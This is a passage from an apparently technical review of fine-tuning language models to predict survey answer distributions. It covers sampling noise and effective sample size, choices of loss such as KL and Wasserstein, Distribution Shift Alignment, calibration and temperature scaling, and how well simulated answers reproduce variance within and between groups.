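Survey weights make the shares more representative but also noisier, because a few heavily weighted people can dominate. If the weights are unrelated to the answers, the variance of a weighted share is p(1 − p) Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted sample has the same variance when its size is

effective n = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

In the earlier example of four respondents with weights 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, the effective n is 16/5, or 3.2. The formula for expected KL should use 3.2 instead of the headcount of 4.

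The loss of precision from weighting can be severe for small groups. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of 7.2 percentage points for 525 Muslim respondents. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 4.3 points, and one of about 185 people would have a margin of 7.2. For a five-option question, this reduction in effective sample size raises the expected KL from 0.004 to 0.011. In Pew Research Center's *U.S. Muslims Methodology* (2017), the margin for the 385 women is 11.2 points, which implies an effective sample size of about 77. Pew trims the most extreme weights to limit the loss of precision, which introduces a small bias.

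### Noise the loss averages out, and noise the model memorises

Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, sampling noise leaves the best prediction at q = p, just as it did with single answers. For forward KL, averaging over all the samples a pollster might have drawn gives

E[KL(p̂||q)] = KL(p||q) + E[KL(p̂||p)]

Sampling therefore raises the loss by about (K − 1)/(2n) without moving its minimum. Reverse KL and Wasserstein distance are not linear in the target, so sampling can move their minima. Reverse KL pulls predictions towards a geometric mean of the noisy targets, which understates rare answers, and Wasserstein loss pulls them towards the median, as described earlier.

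The formula for forward KL also gives a way to check for overfitting. A model that predicted the true shares exactly would still have an average KL of about 0.02 on five-option targets estimated from 100 people each. If the training KL falls well below that, the model has begun to fit sampling noise.

A model can fit the sampling error in its targets even when the loss is linear in them. Linearity concerns the average over many possible samples, but the model trains on one fixed target for each group and question. A model with few adjustable parameters has to find patterns that many targets share, so independent errors in those targets largely cancel. A more flexible model can reproduce each target along with its error.

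The errors aren't fully independent either. The same people answer every question in a poll, and panel members return for later polls. If the few Muslims in a panel happen to be unusually liberal, many of the group's targets will skew liberal, and the model will learn that skew as if it were true of Muslims in general. Asking the same people more questions won't correct it.

### Remedies and their costs

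The most direct remedy is to multiply each example's loss by its effective n. This follows from maximum likelihood, since n answers with shares p̂ contribute n · H(p̂, q) to the negative log likelihood. But large groups then dominate training, and a small group with distinctive opinions has little influence. A weight of n/(n + c) is a compromise; with c = 100, a target from 1,000 people counts about 7 times as much as one from 15, instead of 67 times. Suh and colleagues weight all groups equally and credit this for the similar improvement across groups. In each of their 22 groups, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed between 38% and 54% of the gap to the limit set by sampling noise.

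Smoothing adds imaginary respondents to the counts. Suppose 15 people choose among five answers, with counts of 0, 3, 4, 7 and 1. Adding one respondent per option changes the target from (0, 0.20, 0.27, 0.47, 0.07) to (0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.10), so no option has zero probability. But smoothing also introduces a bias that doesn't cancel across questions. Averaged over many samples of 15, the smoothed target for the running example is (0.125, 0.20, 0.24, 0.31, 0.125), with a variance of 1.50 instead of 1.33. A model trained on such targets would learn that small groups are more divided than they are. With cross-entropy, a noisy but unbiased target is often better, unless the model is memorising.

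Pooling replaces the imaginary respondents with real ones from related groups. Take the drivers from the earlier example, whose answers differ from the whole group's. If the whole group's shares are known exactly, the mixture with the lowest expected squared error gives the drivers' own answers a weight of

D / (D + V/n)

where D is the sum of squared differences between the drivers' true shares and the whole group's (0.054) and V is the chance that two drivers give different answers (0.75). With 15 drivers the weight is 0.52, and with 100 it is 0.88. The difficulty is that nobody knows D for a particular question. Researchers have to estimate it from other questions, so pooling hides a small group's opinion most on the questions where it is unusually distinctive.

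Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, which leaves less data for training. The held-out data should contain different people as well as different questions, because a bias shared by respondents who appear in both sets would otherwise go unnoticed. Skobelev and colleagues checked their early-stopped models against respondents whose answers they had not used for training or for deciding when to stop.

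Fine-tuning on a very small training set is risky even with early stopping. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two of a model's answers matched and compared this with the rate for people. Of their four models, Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human rate, but after training on small samples from the General Social Survey, its median rate reached 2.22 times the human one. When trained on more than about 3,000 individual answers, all four models were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys.

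### The human lower bound

Sampling error also affects the scores of finished models, because the test targets come from samples. Suh and colleagues use bootstrapping to estimate how well a perfect model could score. They resample each group's respondents with replacement, keeping the group the same size, and recompute the weighted shares for every question. They measure the Wasserstein distance from the original shares and average it over questions. They repeat this 1,000 times, resampling whole people so that errors shared between questions and polls remain in the estimate.

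The average distance is 0.031 on OpinionQA and 0.033 on the General Social Survey. In the running example, a distance of 0.031 corresponds to about 100 effective respondents. Muslims, who made up 0.7% of one poll, have a lower bound of 0.089 on OpinionQA, which corresponds to about 12 effective respondents in the same example. With so few people, the bootstrap is rough because resampling can't produce an answer that nobody gave.

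The best model, Llama-3-70B, scored 0.094 after fine-tuning, so its score could still fall by about two-thirds before reaching the bound of 0.031. If the model's errors and the sampling errors are independent and roughly normal, their squares add, and the model's distance from the group's true opinions is about √(0.094² − 0.031²), or 0.089, rather than the 0.063 given by subtracting the bound from the score. Sampling noise thus accounts for very little of the average score.

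The distinction matters more for small groups. The last column of the table applies the same rough correction.

| Group | Human lower bound | Llama-3-70B after training | Difference | Estimated distance from true opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| Atheist | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.092 |
| Hindu | 0.079 | 0.157 | 0.078 | 0.136 |
| Muslim | 0.089 | 0.144 | 0.055 | 0.113 |

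With simple subtraction, the model appears to predict Muslims' opinions better than white respondents', but after the correction, it predicts Muslims' opinions considerably worse. Raw scores have the opposite fault, because they make the model's predictions for small groups look worse than they are. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the confidence interval around a model's distance from the human answers narrows as the number of respondents grows, so a list of the groups a model predicts worst should account for sample size.

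### Distribution Shift Alignment

A researcher who already has a sample of answers to a question could simply report the share of respondents who gave each answer. Huang and colleagues use this as a baseline, and ordinary training hardly improved on it. Their method, Distribution Shift Alignment (DSA), tries to improve on it by sharing information between subgroups.

They tested it on two rounds of the European Social Survey, the World Values Survey, the Chinese General Social Survey and the China Family Panel Studies. For each of 20 questions per survey, they chose five or six background questions, such as age and political orientation, and defined a subgroup as everyone with the same answers to all of them. The training samples had 4,000 people for the European and World Values surveys, 2,000 for the Chinese General Social Survey and 1,000 for the family panel. They treated the full datasets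 as the ground truth.

DSA's first stage trains the model on each subgroup's observed answer shares. Huang and colleagues write the loss as reverse KL, which is poorly suited to small subgroups because many answer options have no respondents. They say they follow Suh and colleagues, who use forward KL, so the formula may not match the code.

The second stage uses quantile mapping to compare subgroups that differ in one attribute. It ranks the people in each subgroup by their answers and compares the answers at equal ranks. In the running example, the driver 25% of the way up the ranking answers 2 and the non-driver at the same rank answers 3, a shift of +1. At 45%, the answers are 2 and 4, a shift of +2.

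DSA estimates such shifts from the first-stage predictions and pools them over all pairs of subgroups that differ in the same way, such as rural and urban. It then applies the pooled shift to the prediction for one subgroup and trains the model so that its prediction for the other subgroup matches the result. Only the smaller subgroup's prediction receives a gradient, because its data are noisier. Both subgroups must have at least 10 respondents.

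The table gives average Wasserstein distances from the full data, in scale points, over five random samples.

| Model | Sample shares | First-stage KL training | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.135 | 0.121 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

DSA was closer than the sample to the true answer distribution in 94% to 99% of subgroups, depending on the survey. For KL training alone, the range was 48% to 63%, little better than chance. DSA's advantage shrinks as the sample grows, and it doesn't hold in every case. With Llama3-8B, DSA was marginally worse than the sample on one round of the European survey (0.139 against 0.137). On the family panel, its Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.011, against 0.008 for the sample.

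Huang and colleagues calculate that DSA needs 53% to 69% less data for the same accuracy. The average distances suggest a smaller saving of about 38%, because sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so getting from 0.135 to 0.106 would take a sample about 1.6 times as large. The higher estimates are possible if DSA loses accuracy more slowly than the raw shares do as the sample shrinks.

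DSA assumes that an attribute shifts everyone's answers in the same way. Suppose a university education raises support for a policy from 70% to 85% among Democrats but lowers it from 35% to 25% among Republicans. The pooled shift is then about +2.5 points, and the targets for both groups of graduates are wrong by 12.5 points. Sample shares have a standard error that large only when they come from about 8 to 12 people, so the raw shares would be the better target for any larger subgroup. DSA's success in most subgroups suggests that interactions this strong were uncommon in the questions tested, but they may be common on partisan issues.

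Huang and colleagues formally assume that each attribute multiplies the probability of each answer by its own factor. Interactions, such as the one between education and party, violate this assumption, but correlations between attributes, such as old age and rural life, do not. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the assumption as independence between background variables, and take it as reassuring that DSA works when those variables are correlated.

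The proof for DSA also covers a different operation from quantile mapping. Suppose 30% of older men, 50% of young men and 50% of older women answer yes to a question. Multiplying ratios of probabilities, as in the proof, gives a prediction of 70% for young women. Quantile mapping instead ranks each group's answers, with yes at the top, and compares them rank by rank. Older and young men differ only between 30% and 50% of the way down. Older women at those ranks already say yes, so adding the shift leaves the prediction at 50%. Longer answer scales leave more room for answers to shift, but the evidence for DSA still comes from its results rather than the proof.

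### Fine-tuning on a pilot sample

Many surveys start with a small pilot, an obvious source of training data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tested this with a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 74 respondents and predicted the other 1,392 people's ratings from their demographics, attitudes and media use.

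One version of the model learned to write its ratings as text, and another learned to choose among five classes through a small added network, with cross-entropy as the loss. Each respondent's "discernment" was their average rating of true claims minus their average rating of false ones. The Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions of discernment was 0.17 for the version with the added network, 0.63 for the version that wrote text, and 0.23 for the best prompting method. Predictions from the version with the added network had a correlation of 0.37 with individuals' real discernment, which explains about 14% of the variance.

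The results were weaker for conservatives. Choi and colleagues measured how well the model reproduced the correlations between discernment and respondents' characteristics, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.65. A random pilot of 74 respondents would include only about 11 conservatives. All the results come from one pilot and one training run per method, and the confidence intervals don't account for variation between pilots or between training runs.

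Choi and colleagues didn't report the pilot's own distribution as a baseline, but their results contain a hint about its averages. They also tested rectification, which uses the model only to adjust the human average:

estimate = pilot average + λ (model's average for everyone else − model's average for the pilot)

where λ is smaller when the model predicts the pilot's answers less well. Four very different prompting methods all gave almost the same corrected averages, about 2.12 for false claims and 3.08 for true ones, so the pilot's own averages were probably close to those. The real values were 2.04 and 3.13. The fine-tuned model's were 2.01 and 3.23, closer for false claims and further off for true ones.

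Rectification fails if the model has memorised the pilot. Then λ is 1, the model's average for the pilot cancels the pilot's real average, and only the uncorrected prediction remains. Researchers therefore have to divide a small sample between training and correction. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, recommend using most of it for correction. With 100 human answers to a question, rectification with a tuned λ reduced the average error in estimated means from 35–86% to 3–5%. But adding the models' predictions to the human answers improved precision only as much as one to seven more respondents would have.

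## How the loss affects calibration

A calibrated model's probabilities match how often answers occur, so answers it assigns a probability of 35% turn up 35% of the time. Most research on calibration concerns questions with one correct answer. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so researchers must decide what to compare the probabilities with. If they choose the majority answer, a model that predicts the survey distribution perfectly will look badly calibrated.

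### Calibration to the majority and to people

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by the probability the model assigns to its top choice. For each bin, it computes the gap between the average of that probability and the share of top choices that are correct. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size.

Suppose ECE counts the most common answer as correct. A model that predicts the running example exactly gives "Agree", the most common answer, a probability of 0.35. Its accuracy on such predictions is 1 and its confidence is 0.35, so its calibration error is 0.65. A model that gives "Agree" a probability of 0.99 has an error of 0.01, although 65% of the group answered something else.

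*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) found the same problem in real data. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A predictor that returned the share of annotators who chose each label had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label, while the language model RoBERTa scored an apparently better 0.14. More data doesn't fix this. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) proves that a perfect model's ECE stays above zero when a threshold turns probabilities into yes-or-no labels. In the paper's simulation, the ECE was 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 cases.

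A perfect model appears miscalibrated because its predictions are scored against the majority label, not because they are binned. If the "correct" answer is instead that of a randomly chosen respondent, answers to which the model assigns 35% probability are correct 35% of the time, and its ECE approaches zero as the number of respondents grows.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring the total variation distance between the predicted and human distributions for each item. This is stricter than calibration as usually defined, which only requires a prediction to match the average over all the cases that get it.

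### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can meet the looser standard without distinguishing between the groups it describes. In the earlier example, drivers and non-drivers each make up half of the whole group, and their answers average to p. A model that predicts p for both is calibrated, because 10% of the people for whom it predicts "Strongly disagree" with probability 0.10 do strongly disagree. However, its predictions are useless for comparing drivers with non-drivers.

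A proper score can be split into parts that separate this fault from miscalibration. Let c be the average answer distribution of all the cases that get the same prediction q. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over those cases is H(c, q), which equals H(c) + KL(c||q). The entropy H(c) is in turn the average of H(p) over the cases plus the average of KL(p||c). Putting these together and averaging over all predictions gives

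expected cross-entropy = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p||c)] + E[KL(c||q)]

E[H(p)] is the disagreement within each group, which no prediction for the group can remove. E[KL(p||c)] is the information lost by giving different groups the same prediction, and E[KL(c||q)] is miscalibration. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives this split for any proper score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) gives a related version that starts from the entropy of everyone's answers and subtracts what the forecasts reveal about differences between cases.

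The table applies the formula to three models. The "sharpened" model squares each group's true shares and rescales them, so it predicts that 77% of non-drivers will agree when 52% do.

| Prediction | Disagreement | Information lost | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p for both groups | 1.36 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Each group's shares, sharpened | 1.36 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.49 |
| Each group's exact shares | 1.36 | 0 | 0 | 1.36 |

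The top two models have almost the same loss but opposite faults. Dividing the sharpened model's logits by 2 makes it perfect. The uninformative model gives the same output for drivers and non-drivers, so no correction to that output can help. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that, in general, correcting predictions afterwards can reduce only miscalibration. The uninformative model's fault also appears in Ma and colleagues' Pew experiment when every group is given the overall shares.

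On real surveys, nearly every question and group gets a slightly different prediction, so c has to be estimated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest fitting a correction on separate data and measuring how much it changes the predictions. A simpler check for lost information is to name the wrong group in the prompt, as Cao and colleagues did with countries, and see how much worse the predictions get.

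### Where each loss stops pushing

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the model's probability minus the target. With a soft label, the gradient is zero when q = p. With the majority label, the gradient on "Agree" is q₄ − 1, which reaches zero only when "Agree" has all the probability, and that would take an infinite logit gap. If training adjusts the logits directly from a uniform prediction with a step size of 1, the majority label raises the probability of "Agree" to 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.99 after 100 and 0.999 after 1,000. With the soft label, it rises to 0.35 and stays there. A model trained on majority labels can give less confident predictions when it can't predict the majority answer, but on questions it has memorised, its confidence depends on how long training lasts and not on how people answered.

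When a model can't tell groups apart, its best shared prediction for them under a proper loss is their average, which is exactly c, so the model loses information but stays calibrated. Wasserstein loss and reverse KL don't guarantee this. In the earlier examples of two opposed groups, Wasserstein loss favoured the larger group's answers and reverse KL overstated "Neither".

The table shows whether a model that minimises each loss exactly is calibrated on the population it was trained on. "Groups confused" means that groups with different answers get the same prediction.

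| Loss | Exact shares, groups told apart | Exact shares, groups confused | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, forward KL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Squared cumulative, threshold cross-entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wasserstein | Yes | No | No |
| Jensen-Shannon, plain or cumulative | Yes | No | No |
| Reverse KL | Yes | No | Infinite loss |
| Ordinal log-loss, distance-smoothed targets | No | No | No |

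Among the order-aware losses, then, only the squared cumulative loss and threshold cross-entropy have the same guarantee as cross-entropy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* makes reverse KL look worse than it is by stating that its loss for a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is lowest at (1, 0, 0). The loss for that prediction is 0.51, but the loss for matching the target is zero.

None of these guarantees extends to new questions. A model that has memorised its training targets may make equally confident predictions for unfamiliar and familiar questions, whichever loss it was trained with.

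### Soft and hard labels compared

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* tests soft labels against majority labels on three datasets: ChaosNLI; a set of texts, each rated for politeness by about seven people; and 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, chosen to include many that people find hard to classify. The researchers trained only a small classifier on top of large, frozen pretrained networks, and searched for the best settings separately for each kind of label. The figures are averages over ten seeds.

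| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard photographs | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

KL fell on all three, by an average of 20%, and accuracy either stayed the same or rose. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. Soft labels also made the models more uncertain on the items that divided people. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the human labels rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

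The models trained on majority labels began to overfit earlier, with their validation loss rising after fewer epochs. The two validation losses use different targets, so their values aren't comparable. But the timing is consistent with the gradients, which keep making the model more certain, so its loss grows on each example where its top choice is wrong.

Collecting many labels per item can also correct wrong original labels, which might account for some of the benefit that researchers credit to soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separate the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They asked 480 people to label images of digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possibilities, and collected about six responses per image. Some digits were handwritten, and a generative model made the others by blending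 two digits. The table gives the KL divergence from the human distribution for LeNet, a small image network, on images where the annotators disagreed.

| Training labels | Handwritten digits | Blended digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.214 | 1.612 |
| New majority labels | 1.661 | 0.905 |
| Soft labels from annotators | 0.669 | 0.479 |

Correcting the majority labels reduced KL, but on the handwritten digits nearly two-thirds of the total reduction came from switching from corrected majority labels to soft labels. On images where the annotators were unanimous, the two gave almost the same KL, as expected, because the labels are identical there. Soft labels also made the model's confidence match annotators' uncertainty more closely. Late in training on the handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure about an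 image was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels.

The original labels for the blended digits were distributions produced by another model. They did worse than the annotators' majority labels, so a soft label helps only if it reflects what people think. This is a reason not to fill gaps in survey data with distributions generated by a language model.

Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that about six labels per image are enough to clearly improve calibration. Opinion questions would probably need more, because people disagree about them far more than about most images of digits. In the survey data comparison by Suh and colleagues described earlier, majority labels produced only a small part of the improvement that soft labels did.

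### Correcting predictions afterwards

If miscalibration were a model's only fault, researchers could leave the model alone and adjust its output. Temperature scaling, the simplest adjustment, divides every logit by the same positive number τ, so that

ln(qᵢ/qⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ)/τ

The sign of the right-hand side doesn't depend on τ, so changing the temperature never changes which of two options has the higher probability. Raising τ only moves the distribution towards uniform. Suppose a model swaps two shares in the running example and predicts 0.35 for "Disagree" and 0.20 for "Agree". The best temperature, about 1.6, changes these to 0.29 and 0.21 and lowers the KL from 0.084 to 0.068, but the model still predicts that more people disagree than agree.

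In Jo's OpinionQA experiment, using one temperature for all questions achieved just over half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Even a separate temperature for each question, fitted to the true answers, left an average Wasserstein distance of 0.11, because a single number can't fix errors in the order or relative size of the answer shares. The fine-tuned model had a distance of 0.12 on its training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so it had barely overfitted.

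Temperature scaling can also improve calibration against the majority label without bringing predictions much closer to the human distributions. When Baan and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa, ECE against the majority label fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the human distributions only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling produced fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

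More flexible corrections can change the order. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted regressions that correct the share a model predicts for each option, then rescaled the corrected shares to sum to one. They tested this on 92 survey questions. The score was 100 minus the Wasserstein distance as a percentage of its maximum. The correction raised the score in 95% of settings, by 16.3 points on average, but made predictions worse for some groups. They report that one to ten example distributions can be enough to fit it.

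Part of that gain may come from discarding what the model predicted. On the World Values Survey, with no group named in the prompt, nine of the fifteen combinations of model and method have exactly the same corrected score, 80.3. This would happen if the regression had learned to return the same share for every input, because rescaling would then produce a uniform distribution. A corrected score can therefore be high even when the correction has removed all the information in the model's predictions.

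Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, designed a correction for ordered scales that needs few labels. Mixing a prediction with the overall average, another common remedy, can't move probability to a neighbouring option. If the model is certain of "Neither", the corrected share for "Agree" can never exceed its overall average. CORDIAL instead spreads the probability of each option y over the scale in a bell shape:

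corrected share of z = ρ Σ_y q(y) G(z | s·y + d) + (1 − ρ) π(z), with G(z | m) ∝ exp(−κ(z − m)²)

Here π is the overall distribution of labels, d shifts predictions along the scale, s stretches or compresses them, κ sets how narrow each bell is, and ρ is the weight on the model's prediction. The fifth parameter is a temperature applied to q beforehand. With d = 0.5, κ = 0.5, s = 1 and ρ = 1, a prediction with all its probability on "Neither" becomes (0.02, 0.13, 0.36, 0.36, 0.13). The full method averages over plausible parameter values and combines the result with simpler corrections.

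On product reviews and transcribed speech, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labels. For music reviews with 20 labels, its loss was 0.47, compared with 0.69 for temperature scaling and 0.98 for Dirichlet calibration, which has 30 parameters on a five-point scale. Dirichlet calibration was clearly better only with 500 to 2,000 labels. Wang and colleagues didn't test surveys, where one shift may not suit every question. For example, a model that overstates agreement needs a downward shift if "Strongly agree" is option 5 and an upward one if it is option 1.

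They also prove that their structured correction never reverses the order of two predictions along the scale. This is a safeguard when there are few labels, but a model that wrongly expects drivers to be keener on free public transport than non-drivers will still do so after correction. Fixing that requires training, which changes how the model uses the prompt. Suh and colleagues found evidence of such a change. After fine-tuning, their model's predictions for a given level of education were closer to the real answers of people with similar education than to those of people whose education differed more. The model didn't show this pattern before fine-tuning. The pattern also held for four education groups that were missing from the training data, so the model hadn't merely become less certain.

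A researcher can also fine-tune with soft labels and then fit a single temperature parameter on held-out questions, which removes any remaining overconfidence.

### Instruction-tuned starting points

Instruction tuning tends to make models more accurate but less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions with correct answers. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and ECE by 13.1%, and putting the question in chat format raised ECE by a further 2.7%. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning lowers the entropy of models' text while raising their log loss, so the models become more certain without predicting better.

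The tuned models may still contain information about how opinions vary. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) finds that they generally do better than base models when prompted to estimate the share of people who would choose each answer. In Kambhatla and colleagues' tests, distributions that models wrote out scored 80.1 on average before correction, compared with 64.0 for distributions built from repeated single answers. Much of the error in an instruction-tuned model's answer probabilities may therefore be miscalibration, which training on soft labels should remove quickly.

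That is roughly what happened to Llama-2-7B-chat in Suh and colleagues' experiment, where training brought it almost level with its base model on OpinionQA. On the General Social Survey, where its distance from the human answers started at 0.383, it stayed clearly behind the base model. Training on Pew questions may have corrected the overconfidence only on questions that resemble Pew's, or the chat model may have learned less about the groups. Fitting a temperature to each trained model on some of the General Social Survey questions would help distinguish these explanations, since it would correct only overconfidence.

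One pair of models from 2023 can't establish a general rule, and Cao and colleagues' results weakly suggest the opposite. On the World Values Survey, their Llama3-8B-Instruct did much worse than its base version before fine-tuning and slightly better afterward.

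## How the loss affects the spread of answers

Survey answers vary in three ways. Members of the same group answer the same question differently, which response variance measures. Groups differ from each other on average. Each person's answers to different questions also tend to be correlated. For example, someone who wants free public transport is probably more likely to want cycle lanes too. A model can reproduce one of these patterns well and the others badly, and the loss partly determines which.

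### Variation within and between groups

The law of total variance ties the spread inside groups to the differences between them:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 20% of the first group and 80% of the second say yes. If "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1, the variance within each group is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The group averages are 0.2 and 0.8, each 0.3 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09. The total variance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

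If the model can't distinguish the groups, it minimizes cross-entropy by predicting the average, (0.5, 0.5), for both. The predicted variance within each group rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the difference between the groups disappears. A model that perfectly learns majority labels instead predicts (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the variance within each group falls to 0 and all of the variance is between the groups.

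Most models fall somewhere between telling the groups apart reliably and confusing them. On a new question, a model might infer that the "yes" share is 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other, but with only 75% confidence about which group is more in favour. Expected cross-entropy is then lowest when the model predicts a "yes" share of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65 for the group more likely to be in favour and 0.35 for the other. This predicted gap of 0.3 is half the real gap of 0.6.

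| Prediction | Within groups | Between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy, 75% sure which group is which | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy, groups confused | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Majority labels, learned perfectly | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In all four rows, half of the whole population says yes, so a researcher who checked the simulated answers only against the national result would find no fault with any of them.

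With majority labels, the total variance doesn't always match the real total. In the running example, the average variance is 1.00 within drivers and non-drivers and 0.32 between them. A model that doesn't distinguish the two groups predicts a variance of 1.33 within each and 0 between them. Majority labels give "Disagree" for drivers and "Agree" for non-drivers, so the variance is 0 within groups and 1.00 between them, about three times the real figure. Majority labels can also erase a difference between groups. If 80% of one group and 60% of another say yes, the label is "yes" for both.

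Models trained with cross-entropy should therefore overstate disagreement within groups and understate differences between them, especially on new questions. Training on single sampled answers has the same effect as training on soft labels. But a model that memorises noisy targets makes small groups look more distinctive than they are.

### Response variance in practice

Untuned chat models usually give answers that vary too little, whereas training with cross-entropy tends to make answers vary too much. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* measured this on 22 questions that the Baltimore Area Survey introduced in 2026. The researchers registered their predictions in July 2026, before anyone had answered, so the models could not have memorised the results. They built one simulated respondent from each of 1,271 people who took the 2025 survey, giving GPT-4.1 the person's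 profile and answers to 258 earlier questions. They compared the simulated answers with those of 1,161 real respondents.

With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.06 for the untuned model and 0.10 for people. Two fine-tuned versions, one trained on 2024 data and one on 2025 data, both reached 0.09, closing three-quarters of the gap. The researchers don't name the loss, but the targets were the written answers of 85 real respondents, so the training was in effect next-token cross-entropy on hard labels. The respondents gave about 2,500 answers, which is very little data for an improvement of this size.

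The remaining shortfall may come from the sampling temperature. The researchers drew one answer per simulated person at a temperature of 0.3, which favours the most likely options. At that temperature, a model that had learned the running example perfectly would produce answers with a variance of 0.53 instead of 1.33. Differences between the profiles still add variance, so the effect on the Baltimore figures was probably smaller. At a temperature of 1, the tuned models' answers might even have varied more than people's answers do.

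Tuning widened the spread of answers but did not always put the extra probability on the right ones, so a realistic average variance did not mean realistic distributions. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rejected equality with the human answers on 20 of the 22 questions for the untuned model, and on 21 and 22 for the tuned ones. These counts mean little alone, because with samples this large a gap of about 6 percentage points is enough for rejection, but many of the gaps were far larger. In the untuned model's answers, 85% of residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real residents. The largest gap on that question fell only from 0.63 to 0.54 and 0.57 after tuning. The gap fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25 on how hard it would be to find an equivalent home, but grew from 0.34 to 0.42 and 0.53 on how many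 neighbours people know by name.

The tuned models also predicted only moderately well which questions would divide people most. The rank correlation between predicted and observed variances rose with tuning from 0.31 to 0.44 and 0.43, while the correlation between two random halves of the human sample was 0.92. Copying the variance of the most similarly worded question from the 2025 survey gave a correlation of 0.43, about the same as either tuned model.

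A model's probabilities can also have the right spread but lose it when researchers turn them into answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 14 "decision models", commercial language models that return a probability for every point of a rating scale instead of text. They compared the models' output with a workplace survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions. The models' probabilities, averaged over respondents, were much closer to the human distributions than the answers obtained by rounding each respondent's expected score to a whole number.

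Fine-tuned models can also give answers that vary too much. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) compared two ways of making the small model Phi-3 answer World Values Survey questions like a member of a given group. Describing the group in the prompt often collapsed the answers onto a single stereotypical option. OpinionGPT, which has a separate set of LoRA weights for each group, trained on Reddit posts by its members, often gave answers that varied more than those of real people. OpinionGPT wasn't trained on survey shares, so its excess variance isn't evidence about soft-label losses, but it shows that more spread is not always an improvement.

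### Differences between groups

The untuned model in the Baltimore study had something like the majority-label pattern, with too little variation within groups and too much between some of them. Across the 21 questions where the researchers could compare groups, the model predicted an average gap of 0.72 standard deviations between full-time workers and unemployed people, compared with 0.32 among real residents. Between city and county residents, it predicted 0.45, compared with 0.29. The predicted gaps were too large partly because the researchers divided them by the standard deviation of the model's own answers, which was too small. The model did not exaggerate every gap, however. Its predicted gap between conservatives and liberals was about the right size on average, but usually appeared on the wrong questions.

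For each new question, Cao and colleagues measured how similar a model's predictions were across countries and compared this with the similarity of the countries' real answers. The predictions of every model they examined, trained or not, varied less between countries than the survey answers did. For the trained models, this fits the averaging described above.

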